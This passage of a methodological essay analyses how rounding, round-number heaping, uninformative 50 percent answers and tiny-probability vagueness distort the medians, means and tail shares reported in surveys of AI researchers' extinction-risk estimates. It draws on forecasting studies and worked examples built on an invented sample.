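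The questions also differ, since the public survey asked about extinction by 2100 and the AI Impacts survey asks about extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. Respondents who consider extinction nearly impossible may find disempowerment easier to imagine, so they might keep a higher answer even after seeing a list of rare events.

In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), the institute reported that it was testing new ways to ask about very small probabilities. One possibility was to ask only whether the risk in question is higher or lower than a known risk, such as being killed by lightning. This would avoid the choice between percentages and odds, at least at first. Someone who had answered 5 percent would have to decide whether they really think extinction is more likely than a death from lightning.

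In late 2025, a researcher at the institute said that LEAP, its expert panel on AI, would include tests of how the wording and presentation of questions affect the answers. Neither these tests nor the project on small probabilities seems to have produced published results on the two formats so far. The AI Impacts survey already assigns its extinction questions at random, so it could compare the formats by adding a version that asks for the general probability as 1 in X.

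## Do experts and practised forecasters answer more finely?

Professional economic forecasters give finer probabilities than the public, but most of their answers are still multiples of 5. In the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, economists at banks, research institutes and other organisations estimate every quarter how likely US output is to fall from one quarter to the next. *Rounding Behaviour of Professional Macro-Forecasters* (Clements, 2021) examined the answers from 1981 to 2019, about 5,000 for each forecast period. The table shows the percentage of forecasters who gave each of the more common answers.

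| Answer | Current quarter | A year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.2 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 16.8 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 14.4 | 17.9 |
| 15 | 5.4 | 11.2 |
| 20 | 6.1 | 15.6 |
| 25 | 3.3 | 9.5 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| 40 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 60 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Overall, 85 percent of the economists' answers about the current quarter and 88 percent of those about a year ahead were multiples of 5. In the Health and Retirement Study, 96 to 98 percent of answers to the questions about losing a job and a depression were multiples of 5. The economists also used 5 and 15 much more often. Near the ends of the scale, their year-ahead answers included 68 odd multiples of 5 for every 100 multiples of 10, compared with 18 among older Americans asked about a depression.

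The same economists are much more precise about inflation. Only 17 to 19 percent of their inflation forecasts were multiples of half a percentage point, about the share expected by chance if every forecast had one decimal place. In a survey of consumers, nearly half of the inflation forecasts were multiples of 5. An economist who forecasts inflation of 2.3 percent may still put the chance of a fall in output at 10 or 20 percent. Similarly, AI researchers may not state precise probabilities even though they work with precise numbers.

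Answers of 50 are rare among the economists. If the share at 50 were the average of the shares at 40 and 60, it would be between 1.4 and 2 percent, depending on the period. The actual share was between 1.7 and 3 percent, so at most about one answer in a hundred could be an uninformative 50. This is encouraging for surveys of experts, but economists have decades of data on how often output falls. AI researchers have no such record for human extinction, so "I don't know" would be a more natural reply for them.

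### Does rounding make forecasts worse?

Economists who gave more multiples of 10 tended to be less accurate. The correlation between rounding and inaccuracy was 0.60 for forecasts of the current quarter and 0.36 for forecasts a year ahead, not counting answers of 0 as rounded.

To find out whether rounding itself made forecasters less accurate, Clements simulated forecasters who made the best use of their information and then rounded some of their answers to the nearest 10 percent. The rounding reduced their accuracy by about half a percent or less on average. Weaker forecasters therefore probably round more, and the rounding itself does little harm to their accuracy.

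However, this measure of accuracy compares forecasts with what happened, not with what people believed. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the score is on average

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

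The first part comes from chance, and even a perfect forecaster can't avoid it. Someone who correctly believes that the probability is 7 percent but says 5 raises their expected score by only 0.6 percent, from 0.0651 to 0.0655, even though their answer is more than a quarter below their belief. An extinction survey is meant to measure what people believe, so the relevant error is the gap between belief and answer. In Clements's simulation, too, rounding mattered much more when the rounded forecasts were compared with the true probabilities.

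### Judgement and formal models

Professional forecasters in the United States and the euro area also divide a total probability of 100 percent among possible ranges of inflation, growth and unemployment. Glas and Hartmann (2022) examined these forecasts for 2000 to 2017 in *Uncertainty measures from partially rounded probabilistic forecast surveys*. In 74 to 79 percent of the forecasts, depending on the survey and the topic, most of the probabilities were multiples of 5.

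Forecasters who rounded gave a probability above 0 to about four ranges on average, while the others usually used about twice as many. The rounders therefore appeared more certain, but when they forecast a year or more ahead, their errors were much larger than their stated uncertainty implied. The mismatch between error and stated uncertainty was smaller for forecasters who did not round.

The rounders' variance, a measure of stated uncertainty, was about half that of the other forecasters. Rounding alone cannot explain this difference, because when Glas and Hartmann rounded the finer forecasts to the nearest 5 themselves, the variance fell by only 7 to 11 percent. The rounders seem to have left out unlikely outcomes. An AI researcher with the same habit might answer 0 to an extinction question without having considered whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

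Many of the finer numbers may come from formal models. In a special survey in 2008, 79 percent of the euro-area forecasters said they based their probabilities on judgement, and the other 21 percent used some kind of model. In the regular survey that quarter, an average of 21 percent did not round. These may have been the same forecasters, but nobody outside the central bank can check, because the individual replies to the special survey are not public. If so, fine answers often reflect a calculation rather than a finer sense of probability. AI researchers have no comparable model of human extinction, so they are more like the forecasters who rely on judgement.

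### The 2005 survey on avian flu

In October 2005, when many people feared that avian flu would cause a pandemic, the epidemiologist Larry Brilliant convened a meeting of public health experts and technology experts. Before they met, Fischhoff, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues asked them for the probability that the H5N1 virus would become "an efficient human-to-human transmitter" within three years.

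*Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that most of the public health experts answered around 10 percent and a minority gave higher figures. The technology experts' answers were higher. So the specialists' answers were distributed much like those in the AI Impacts survey, with many at a low round number and a smaller group well above it.

The technology experts may have listened to both groups of specialists and sided with the more worried one. Fischhoff thinks it more likely that they saw how concerned the specialists were and assumed the probability was high. But the specialists had good reason for concern even at a probability of 10 percent, because they expected the virus to kill about 15 percent of the people who caught it. An outsider who hears only the concern can't tell whether it comes from a high probability or from severe consequences.

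AI researchers know how AI systems work, but the chance of extinction also depends on weapons, politics and how institutions respond to a crisis. Researchers are not experts on those topics, so some may give a high probability because their colleagues are worried, while others who have never met a worried colleague might conclude that the probability is tiny.

### How much information fine forecasts contain

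If forecasters can't tell 12 percent from 7, replacing both answers with the same number should not reduce accuracy. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this with 888,328 forecasts about world politics, made by 1,832 people on 380 questions. The forecasts came from a tournament, held from 2011 to 2015, in which volunteers answered questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

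These forecasters gave more finely graded answers than the economists. Multiples of 10 made up 49 percent of their answers, other multiples of 5 made up 25 percent, and about a quarter were numbers such as 3 or 62. They were also in a contest that measured their accuracy, so they had more reason to think about each number than survey respondents do.

Friedman and colleagues made the forecasts coarser in three steps:

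1. They calculated the Brier score of the original forecasts on each question.
2. They divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into equal bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. With three bins, every forecast above 67 percent became 83.3.
3. They calculated the score again and recorded the percentage by which it had risen.

Each number of bins matches a way US intelligence analysts express uncertainty. Seven bins match a scale of phrases from "remote" to "almost certain", three match low, moderate and high confidence, and two match statements such as "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not. The table gives the average increase in the Brier score.

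| Group | 7 bins | 3 bins | 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| People with training who worked in teams | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |
| All forecasters | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |

The superforecasters, here the top 2 percent of performers in each year, lost by far the most. Their percentage losses were large partly because their errors were small to begin with, with an average score of 0.093 compared with 0.189 for the untrained group. A few questions also raised the averages. With seven bins, the median loss was 10.2 percent for superforecasters and 0.2 percent for the untrained group, which was too small to distinguish from no loss.

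### Precision near 0 and 100 percent

Most answers to extinction questions are low, so the results for low forecasts are especially relevant. The next table shows the losses with seven bins, grouped by the original forecast. The upper half of the scale gives the same results, because a 90 percent chance that something happens is a 10 percent chance that it doesn't.

| Original forecast | All forecasters, mean | All forecasters, median | Superforecasters, mean | Superforecasters, median |
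|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 14% | 3.4% | −0.5% | 85.8% | 32.2% |
| 15 to 28% | 4.3% | 3.7% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
| 29 to 42% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 7.0% | 4.1% |
| 43 to 56% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

Rounding made superforecasters' forecasts less accurate everywhere on the scale, and most of all near 0 and 100 percent. For forecasters as a whole, the results near the ends were mixed. Changing every forecast between 0 and 14 percent to about 7 percent reduced accuracy on average but slightly improved it on the median question, apparently because many people's low forecasts were too close to 0.

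It therefore matters whether AI researchers are more like superforecasters or other forecasters. Friedman and colleagues found that people's finer distinctions were more informative if they had practised on more questions, worked in a team or received an hour of training in probability. They detected no difference from education, skill with numbers or a habit of giving finer numbers once they accounted for overall accuracy. Someone who often says 12 or 37 percent is therefore not necessarily better at telling probabilities apart than someone who says 10 or 40. Most AI researchers are highly educated, but few have practised forecasting with feedback.

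Friedman and colleagues rounded each person's forecasts into equal bins and looked for the smallest number of bins at which rounding caused no statistically detectable loss of accuracy. The average superforecaster needed 11.3 bins, each about 9 percentage points wide. This is a cautious minimum, since small losses are hard to detect. It is evidence that superforecasters can tell 10 percent from 20 percent, but it doesn't show that they can tell 1 percent from 2 percent.

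The questions also had much shorter time horizons than extinction questions. On average, people made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed. Results were similar for shorter and longer horizons within the tournament, but none of those horizons was close to a century.

### The spread of answers in the XPT

The XPT encouraged careful answers. Its participants discussed the questions in teams between June and October 2022, wrote down their reasons and could revise their forecasts. These are the median probabilities they gave for human extinction caused by AI:

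| By the end of | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Many participants were clearly willing to give probabilities far below 1 percent. But the median of 0.38 percent may be less precise than it looks, because it could be the rounded average of two middle answers, 0.25 and 0.5 percent.

Half of the superforecasters gave answers between 0 and 0.38 percent for 2100. These answers look close together in percentage points, but they differ by many powers of ten. The highest answer from any superforecaster was about 100 billion times the lowest one above 0, and at least a tenth of the group answered below 1 in 5 million. If they had all rounded to whole percentages, everyone in the lower half would have answered 0.

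Some superforecasters answered exactly 0. One participant later recalled a team member who thought humanity could die out only if God decided to end the world, so at least a few people in the tournament probably meant 0 literally.

The 29 AI experts' answers seem closer together. All but two put the probability of extinction by 2100 between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, with answers spread fairly evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale. The same experts' probabilities for 2030 spanned about ten powers of ten. They agree more about 2100 mainly because they consider extinction by then more likely, and probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 cannot differ by more than a factor of 1,000.

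The wide spread for 2030 could reflect real disagreement among experts about whether AI could become dangerous within eight years. It could also reflect the trouble people have telling tiny probabilities apart. The answers alone do not show how much each explanation contributes.

The experts may have been more worried about AI than the superforecasters, so the gap between the two groups doesn't show that superforecasters are better at expressing small probabilities either. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement see AI as a leading threat to humanity.

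The background material may also have influenced the answers. It listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5 percent. The experts' median was fairly close to that figure, but the superforecasters saw the same list and their median was more than ten times lower. If the list pulled people towards 5 percent, either it affected the superforecasters much less or they started from much lower beliefs.

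Some forecasters still gave careless answers despite the careful procedures. Another participant remembered forecasters who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which can't be right because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050.

### Signs of misreading among AI researchers

AI researchers can also misunderstand questions answered in percentages. For one question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents estimated how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade if only half as much of some input, such as funding or researchers' effort, had been available. An answer of 0 percent meant no difference, and 100 percent meant no progress at all.

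Grace and colleagues found many more answers of 0 and 100 than they had expected, and they suspect that some people misunderstood the question. An answer of 100 meant that half the usual funding would have produced no progress, which is hard to believe. Perhaps some respondents entered the progress that would have remained instead of the progress lost, and used 100 to mean "no difference".

The extinction questions are simpler and ask for a probability instead of a reduction, so they probably cause fewer such mistakes. But the respondents came from the same group of researchers, so it is risky to assume that AI experts always read a percentage question as intended.

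### Why a track record cannot test tiny probabilities

A finely graded answer can still be wrong. The normal way to check a forecaster is to compare many of their forecasts with what happened. If events they call 20 percent likely happen about 20 percent of the time, the forecaster is well calibrated. Weather forecasters do well on this test, according to Issues in Science and Technology. When they give a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains about 70 percent of the time. But when the psychologist Philip Tetlock compared foreign policy experts' forecasts with events, he found that the experts were generally overconfident.

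The test needs events that sometimes happen. The table shows what to expect if a forecaster gives the same probability to 100 unrelated events and that probability is correct.

| Stated probability | Expected number of events | Chance that none happens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 1 in 5 billion |
| 5% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0001 | 99.99% |

If none of the 100 events happens, a forecaster who said 20 percent was almost certainly wrong. But that result would be consistent with both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1 million, although those answers differ by a factor of 1,000. It would take about 3,000 events with none happening to make 1 in 1,000 look doubtful by the usual statistical standard, and about 3 million for 1 in 1 million.

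The Brier score gives forecasters little reason to distinguish between tiny probabilities. A forecaster who says 30 percent when the true probability is 20 percent adds 0.01 to their expected penalty. Saying 1 in 1,000 when the true probability is 1 in 1 million adds only about 0.000001, even though the answer is a thousand times too high. A person can therefore become a superforecaster without showing skill at telling tiny probabilities apart.

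Forecasts of human extinction are even harder to score, because extinction is a single event and nobody would be left to score them if it happened. A person who gave avian flu a 10 percent chance of spreading efficiently among humans and one who gave it 70 percent could both defend their forecasts whatever happened, because a single outcome can only prove forecasts of 0 or 100 percent wrong.

The XPT organisers could not wait until 2100 to judge the long-range forecasts, so they rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. People who are good at this also tend to be more accurate about the near future, but it is unclear whether they are more accurate about the end of the century. If everyone in a group writes 1 in 1,000 for a risk that is really 1 in 1 million, this method gives the best score to whoever predicts that the group will say 1 in 1,000.

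## How much can these habits move a reported median?

Rounding can move a reported median of 5 percent by about 2.5 points in either direction, and deleting every answer of 50 would probably not change it. The median belief could be tiny despite a reported median of 5 percent only if more than half of all respondents believed the probability was tiny. But a median can double when only a few people change their answers, so a difference between two medians may mean much less than it seems to.

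### Counting the answers

AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers to its 2023 survey, so anyone can count how many researchers wrote exactly 0, 1 or 5 percent. The main reports on the survey give only summaries, but readers can use these to work out limits on the counts. On the question with five outcomes, Grace and colleagues report that 57.8 percent of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, and 37.8 percent gave it at least 10 percent. So 42.2 percent answered below 5 percent, and 20 percent answered at least 5 but less than 10 percent.

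When the answers are sorted from lowest to highest, the first answer of 5 or more comes 42.2 percent of the way along. The median is also 5, so everyone between that point and the middle must have answered exactly 5. They make up at least 7.8 percent of respondents, or about 210 people. The share who answered exactly 5 can be at most 20 percent, or about 540 people.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round, but the 2023 round was larger, and the calculations below use its figures. They also use an invented sample of 100 answers, built to resemble the results of the general extinction question:

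| Answer (%) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14 | 16 | 7 | 18 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Running total | 14 | 30 | 37 | 55 | 70 | 79 | 85 | 94 | 98 | 100 |

The 50th and 51st answers are both 5, so the median is 5. The mean is 15.8 and the interquartile range runs from 1 to 20, a width of 19 points. The real survey had a median of 5, a mean of 16.2 and the same width. Many other samples would fit these figures equally well. The number of 5s, 18, is within the limits for the question with five outcomes, though near the top. The number of 50s, nine, is a guess.

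### When everyone rounds by the same rule

If all respondents round by the same rule, two different beliefs may become the same answer, but their order never reverses. The respondent with the median belief therefore still gives the median answer, so the reported median is the median belief, rounded.

Suppose seven people believe the chance of extinction is 0.4, 1.8, 3.1, 6.2, 8.9, 17 and 41 percent. If they all round to the nearest 5, they write 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 15 and 40. The median belief is 6.2 and the median answer is 5, which is 6.2 rounded to the nearest 5. (With an even number of people, the median can be the midpoint of two different answers, and the match is then only approximate.)

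If everyone rounds to the nearest 5 percent, a reported median of 5 percent means the median belief is between 2.5 and 7.5 percent. A larger survey would not narrow this range, because ten thousand respondents rounding this way would report a median of 5 percent whether their median belief was 3 or 7 percent.

The same reasoning applies to any habit that preserves the order of people's beliefs, including the pull toward the middle of the scale. If every answer were a weighted average of the person's belief and a default of 50 percent, with a weight of one twentieth on the default, a median answer of 5 percent would correspond to a median belief of 2.6 percent. If people then also rounded to the nearest 5 percent, the median belief could be anywhere from 0 to 5.3 percent. Unlike rounding, the pull moves all low answers upward, so it can bias a median even when each person's error is small.

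### When people round differently

When people round differently, the order of their answers can be the reverse of the order of their beliefs. If Gita believes the chance is 6 percent and rounds to the nearest 10, she writes 10. If Hugo believes it is 7 percent and rounds to the nearest 5, he writes 5. The median therefore depends on the mix of rounding habits as well as on beliefs. Suppose 100 people all believe the chance is 6 percent. If 51 of them round to the nearest 10 and 49 to the nearest 5, the median is 10. If those numbers are swapped, the median is 5.

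Rounding intervals still give limits for the median belief, even if nobody knows who rounds how:

1. Give each answer the widest interval that rounding could explain: 0 to 5 for a 0, 2.5 to 7.5 for a 5 and 5 to 15 for a 10. Answers of 1 and 2 stay as they are.
2. Replace every answer with the lower end of its interval and find the median. No belief is below its lower end, so the median belief cannot be below this number.
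3. Do the same with the upper ends to find the highest possible median belief.

In the invented sample, the lower ends have a median of 2.5 and the upper ends a median of 7.5, so the possible range is no wider with mixed habits than if everyone rounded to the nearest 5. This is because the 18 people who answered 5 are in the middle of the sorted answers, and the uncertainty about the 0s and 10s on either side is too small to change either median.

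Vagueness widens the range much more. If each answer of 5 percent meant "anywhere from 1 to 20 percent", the same procedure would give limits of 2 and 15 percent. So the reliability of a median of 5 percent depends less on how many researchers round than on whether those who round have a definite probability in mind.

### Deleting the 50s

If we delete the nine 50s from the invented sample, 91 answers remain, and the median, now the 46th answer, is still 5. We would have to delete 26 high answers, more than a quarter of the sample, before the median began to fall.

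Suppose instead that the nine people have no idea and could hold any belief from 0 to 100 percent. Even if all nine believed the chance was 0, the median would stay at 5 percent, because only 46 people would then be below that. The limits that allow for rounding would also stay at 2.5 and 7.5 percent.

The real survey seems to be similarly robust. When AI Impacts pools the three extinction questions, the 45th percentile and the median are both 5%. Deleting a tenth of all respondents from the upper half would move the median to the old 45th percentile, so removing about 260 answers of 50% would leave the pooled median at 5%.

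In the earlier invented sample of twenty people, deleting the 50s lowered the median from 7.5 to 5. The two middle answers were 5 and 10, so removing even one of the highest answers would have lowered the median.

### How many tiny beliefs would it take?

Critics suspect that "5 percent" can stand for something like one in a million. In the next table, this is true of more and more of the invented answers. In each row, the people listed really believe the probability is tiny, and everyone else means what they wrote.

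| Answers that stand for a tiny belief | People | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All the 0s, 1s and 2s | 37 | 5 |
| All the 0s and 13 of the 5s | 27 | 3.5 |
| All the 0s and 14 of the 5s | 28 | 2 |
| All the 0s and 5s | 32 | 2 |
| All the 0s, 1s and 5s | 48 | 2 |
| All the 0s, 1s and 5s, and three of the 2s | 51 | almost 0 |

The median would fall to 2% only if at least 14 of the 18 people who wrote 5% actually believed the probability was tiny. It would fall no further even if all 18 believed this, because the people who wrote 1% and 2% would then be in the middle. For the median to be tiny, nearly everyone who wrote 5% or less must have meant a tiny probability.

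A similar calculation is possible with the real survey's published figures. About 700 of the 1,321 people who answered the general question gave less than 10 percent. For the median belief to be tiny, at least 661 people must hold tiny beliefs. If the answers of 10 percent or more are sincere, about 94 percent of those 700 people must hold tiny beliefs. The equivalent share for the hundred-year question is 85 percent. On the loss-of-control question, only 321 of 661 people answered below 10 percent, so the median would stay at 10 percent even if all 321 held tiny beliefs.

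The college graduates in the Forecasting Research Institute's public survey met this condition when they switched to odds. But far fewer of the higher answers had to change than in the survey of AI researchers, because at least half of the graduates had first written 2 percent or less for extinction caused by AI.

A smaller overstatement shared by many respondents could more realistically distort the median. If everyone who wrote 5 in the invented sample believed 3, the median belief would be 3. That error is far smaller than writing 1 in 20 for a belief of one in a million. In the dementia study, people's first answers tended to overstate small probabilities, which makes an error of this size plausible.

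### Why medians stay still and then jump

*How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) lines up every respondent to the 2022 survey by the probability they gave the extremely bad outcome. If many people give the same answer, the line looks like a staircase, with a wide step at each popular number. The median is the height of the step at the halfway point. As people change their answers, the median stays the same until the edge of that step reaches the halfway point, then jumps to the next step.

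Suppose the invented survey runs five times, and in each new round two people who used to write 5 write 10 instead.

| Round | People who write 5 | People who write 10 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 15 | 5 | 15.8 |
| 2 | 16 | 17 | 5 | 15.9 |
| 3 | 14 | 19 | 5 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 21 | 10 | 16.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 23 | 10 | 16.2 |

Opinion shifts by the same small amount each time, but the median remains unchanged, then doubles, then remains unchanged again.

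A question with broad answer ranges has the same problem. The audience survey at Harvard, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, offered seven ranges. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, 54 chose the same range twice, 29 chose a higher one afterwards and 6 chose a lower one. The median moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, a rise of 20 points between midpoints. The mean, also calculated from midpoints, rose by only 6.4 points.

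Jumps in the median can also make similar groups look different. AI Impacts reports that 54.4 percent of 2023 respondents with five or more years in their field gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, as did 51.4 percent of those with ten or more years and 48 percent of those with twenty or more. It concludes that seniority made little difference, which is fair, since the share falls by only about three points at each step. But fewer than half of the most experienced group answered 5 percent or higher, so that group's median must be below 5 percent, while the other two medians are at least 5 percent. A chart of medians might therefore show a sharp drop at twenty years, even though the shares differ only slightly.

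The same caution applies to the median of 9 percent on the extinction questions among researchers who had thought a lot about the subject. Few people answer 9 percent, so the median probably fell in the sparse range between the clusters of answers at 5 and 10, where a few different answers could have changed it noticeably.

### Medians that repeat

In three rounds of the survey, AI Impacts asked what would happen after high-level machine intelligence exists. One question was whether technological progress would speed up dramatically, for instance tenfold. Another was whether machines would become vastly better than humans at all professions. Grace and colleagues report these medians, each based on between 213 and 371 answers:

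| Event | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic speed-up within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatic speed-up within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Vastly better machines within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Vastly better machines within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Grace and colleagues call the results remarkably stable. The medians are more stable than we would expect even if nobody had changed their mind. Suppose answers were spread smoothly, with about 2 percent on each whole number near the median. In a sample of 300, chance differences in who replies would typically shift the share of answers below a given number near the median by about 3 percentage points, and the median itself by about 1.5 points. With that much variation, it would be a strange coincidence for three medians to come out exactly the same three times.

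Heaping on round numbers makes repeated medians unsurprising. If a fifth of respondents answer exactly 20 and the median falls near the centre of that group, the median moves only when the share of answers below 20 shifts by about 10 percentage points. The repeated medians are therefore evidence against a very large change of opinion, but a moderate change could have gone unnoticed. The only change in the table, from 50 to 60, may also involve few people, since answers of 55 are usually rare.

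In a related question, respondents read an argument that AI would speed up its own development, then chose one of five ranges for how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. The median was in the 41 to 60 percent range in all three rounds, but in 2016 a few different answers would have moved it down to the 21 to 40 percent range. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 round, 26 percent of respondents chose the lowest range and 24 percent the second lowest, so half of the sample, to the nearest percent, was below the median range. By 2023 that share had fallen to 47 percent.

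The median for the extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2022, however, 48 percent of the 559 respondents gave that outcome at least a 10 percent chance. If about a dozen more had done so, the 2022 median would have been 10 percent, and Grace and colleagues could have reported that it halved in 2023, when the share fell by ten percentage points. Instead, they reported no change. They did report that the median for the extremely good outcome halved between 2016 and 2022, from 20 to 10 percent. That may reflect a real loss of optimism, but if few people answered 15, the median could have fallen from 20 to 10 without many people changing their minds.

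A similar survey that Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019 had a median of 2 percent for the extremely bad outcome, compared with 5 percent in the other years. This gap may be less meaningful than it looks, because the 2023 median would also have fallen below 5 if 8 percent of respondents had changed their answers from 5 or above to below 5. Two of the other medians in the 2019 survey were 16 and 27, so its respondents may have rounded less, or the researchers may have processed the answers differently.

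### Is loss of control twice as likely?

The 2023 medians were 10 percent for loss of control and 5 percent for AI advances in general, which could be read to mean that researchers consider the first twice as likely. The table shows how many people answered 10 percent or more on each extinction question, and how many such answers are needed for a median of 10 percent.

| Question | Respondents | Answered 10% or more | Needed for a median of 10 |
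|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | about 621 | 661 |
| Loss of control | 661 | 340 | 331 |
| Hundred-year | 655 | 270 | 328 |

The medians differ by a factor of two because 51 percent of the group asked about loss of control answered 10 percent or more, compared with 47 percent of the other group. If ten of the people who gave 10 percent or more for loss of control had written 5 instead, that median would have been below 10. It would also have been below 10 about one time in four if AI Impacts had drawn another sample of 661 people from a population with the same opinions.

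Answers of 50 also affect the loss-of-control median. Deleting 20 of them, or 3 percent of the group's answers, would bring it below 10. It might then be 8 or 9 if anyone gave those answers, but few people answered between 5 and 10, so it would not take many more deletions to bring the median to 5.

Rounding makes the comparison even less precise. If everyone rounded to the nearest 5, the median beliefs behind the two answers could be 7.4 and 7.6 percent, which are practically equal, or 2.6 and 12.4 percent, which differ by a factor of almost five. If some respondents rounded to the nearest 10, the median belief could even be slightly lower for loss of control than for AI in general.

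The 2022 survey produced the same two medians, which suggests that their order was not due to chance, although only about 150 people answered each question. Between 2022 and 2023, the gap between the means shrank by a third, from 4.8 to 3.2 points. Chance could easily explain that change, given how few people responded in 2022, but if it was real, the medians did not reflect it.

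## How much can they move the mean and the share of researchers at 10 percent or more?

Rounding affects the share of researchers at 10 percent or more much more than the median. In the invented sample of 100 answers, 45 people wrote 10 percent or more, but only 30 wrote more than 10 percent. Rounding hardly affects the mean, but a few high answers do, and some of those may reflect ignorance or carelessness. Deleting the nine answers of 50 percent lowers the mean from 15.8 to 12.4 percent.

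### "At least 10" and "more than 10"

In the preprint on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues write that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. That range covers four questions. The lowest share comes from the question with five outcomes, and the shares for the three extinction questions were 41, 47 and 51 percent.

Because many people answer exactly 10 percent, the share who answer "at least 10" can be much larger than the share who answer "more than 10". The preprint's mistaken wording, "greater than 10%", is still in the journal version that Grace and colleagues published in 2025. IFLScience, a science news site, repeated it and also described the medians of 5 percent as means, although the actual means were about three times as high.

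In the published summaries, 47 percent of respondents to the general question answered 10 percent or more. The upper quartile was at least 19 percent, so at least a quarter answered 19 percent or more. The share who answered more than 10 percent is therefore between 25 and 47 percent, so changing the wording from "10 percent or more" to "more than 10 percent" would lower the reported share by at most 22 percentage points.

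Grace and colleagues report that 71 percent of respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of AI gave the extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought little about them. This pair of shares is wrong whether the wording is "more than 10 percent" or "10 percent or more". If 71 percent of the first group had answered 10 or higher, its median would be at least 10, but the same paper gives it as 5.

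### Beliefs close to the threshold

Suppose Ines believes the chance of extinction is 8 percent, Jonas believes it is 12 percent, and both round to the nearest 5. Both write 10. The share of researchers answering at least 10 percent then includes both, though only Jonas has a belief that high, while the share answering more than 10 percent includes neither.

Rounding to the nearest 5 or 10 can therefore only raise the share of answers that are at least 10 percent and only lower the share that are more than 10 percent. The share of people who really believe the chance is 10 percent or more must lie between the two, which is between 30 and 45 percent in the invented sample. This may not hold if some people round more coarsely, since someone who uses only 0, 50 and 100 would answer 0 if they believed the chance was 12 percent.

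We can roughly guess where in that range the true share lies. When most beliefs are low, there are usually more people just below 10 percent than just above it. Suppose that as many people have beliefs between 5 and 10 percent as between 10 and 20, and likewise for any other doubling. Then, of the people who write 10, 56 percent of those who round to the nearest 5 and 63 percent of those who round to the nearest 10 have a belief below 10. Between 8 and 10 of the 15 people who wrote 10 in the sample would then not belong in the tail, and the tail share would fall from 45 percent to between 35 and 37 percent.

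Data cleaning may add a few more people to the group at 10 percent or more, because the rule that turned "<20" into 20 would also turn "<10" into 10. Probably very few people answered this way.

Rounding affects the mean much less. The sample's mean belief would be about 13 percent if everyone who gave a round answer had rounded up as far as possible, and about 19 percent if they had all rounded down as far as possible. But some people round up and others down, and if both are equally likely, rounding of answers of 5 percent or more would typically shift the mean by only 0.2 points. The 14 people who wrote 0 can only have rounded down, but even if they all believed 5 percent, the mean would rise by only 0.7 points.

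### What the 50s add

Most of the mean comes from a few high answers. In the invented sample, the 15 people who wrote 50 or more account for 9.5 of the 15.8 points, and the nine 50s alone account for 4.5. If some of the 50s mean "I don't know", as the follow-up studies suggest, the mean depends partly on how many people had no belief to report.

A short formula gives the mean after deleting all the 50s. If *m* is the reported mean and *s* is the share of answers that are exactly 50, written as a fraction, the new mean is

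(*m* − 50*s*) / (1 − *s*)

The numerator removes what the 50s contributed, and the denominator adjusts for the smaller number of people. In the sample, this gives (15.8 − 4.5) / 0.91, or 12.4 percent. Similarly, the share at 10 percent or more changes from *t*, also written as a fraction, to (*t* − *s*) / (1 − *s*), which here is 0.36 / 0.91, or about 40 percent.

The next table applies both formulas to the general extinction question, which had a mean of 16.2 percent and a tail share of 47 percent. The summaries do not give how many researchers answered 50 percent, so the table uses several possible values.

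| Share who answered 50 | Mean without them | Share at 10% or more without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.2% | 47% |
| 5% | 14.4% | 44% |
| 10% | 12.4% | 41% |
| 15% | 10.2% | 38% |

The share of researchers who answered 50 percent cannot be much above a quarter, because the upper quartile was at most 24 percent. Within the range in the table, the mean could fall by more than a third, while the share of researchers at 10 percent or more would fall by about a fifth.

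If only six of the nine answers of 50 percent in the sample are uninformative, deleting those six gives a mean of 13.6 percent, with 41 percent of researchers at 10 percent or more.

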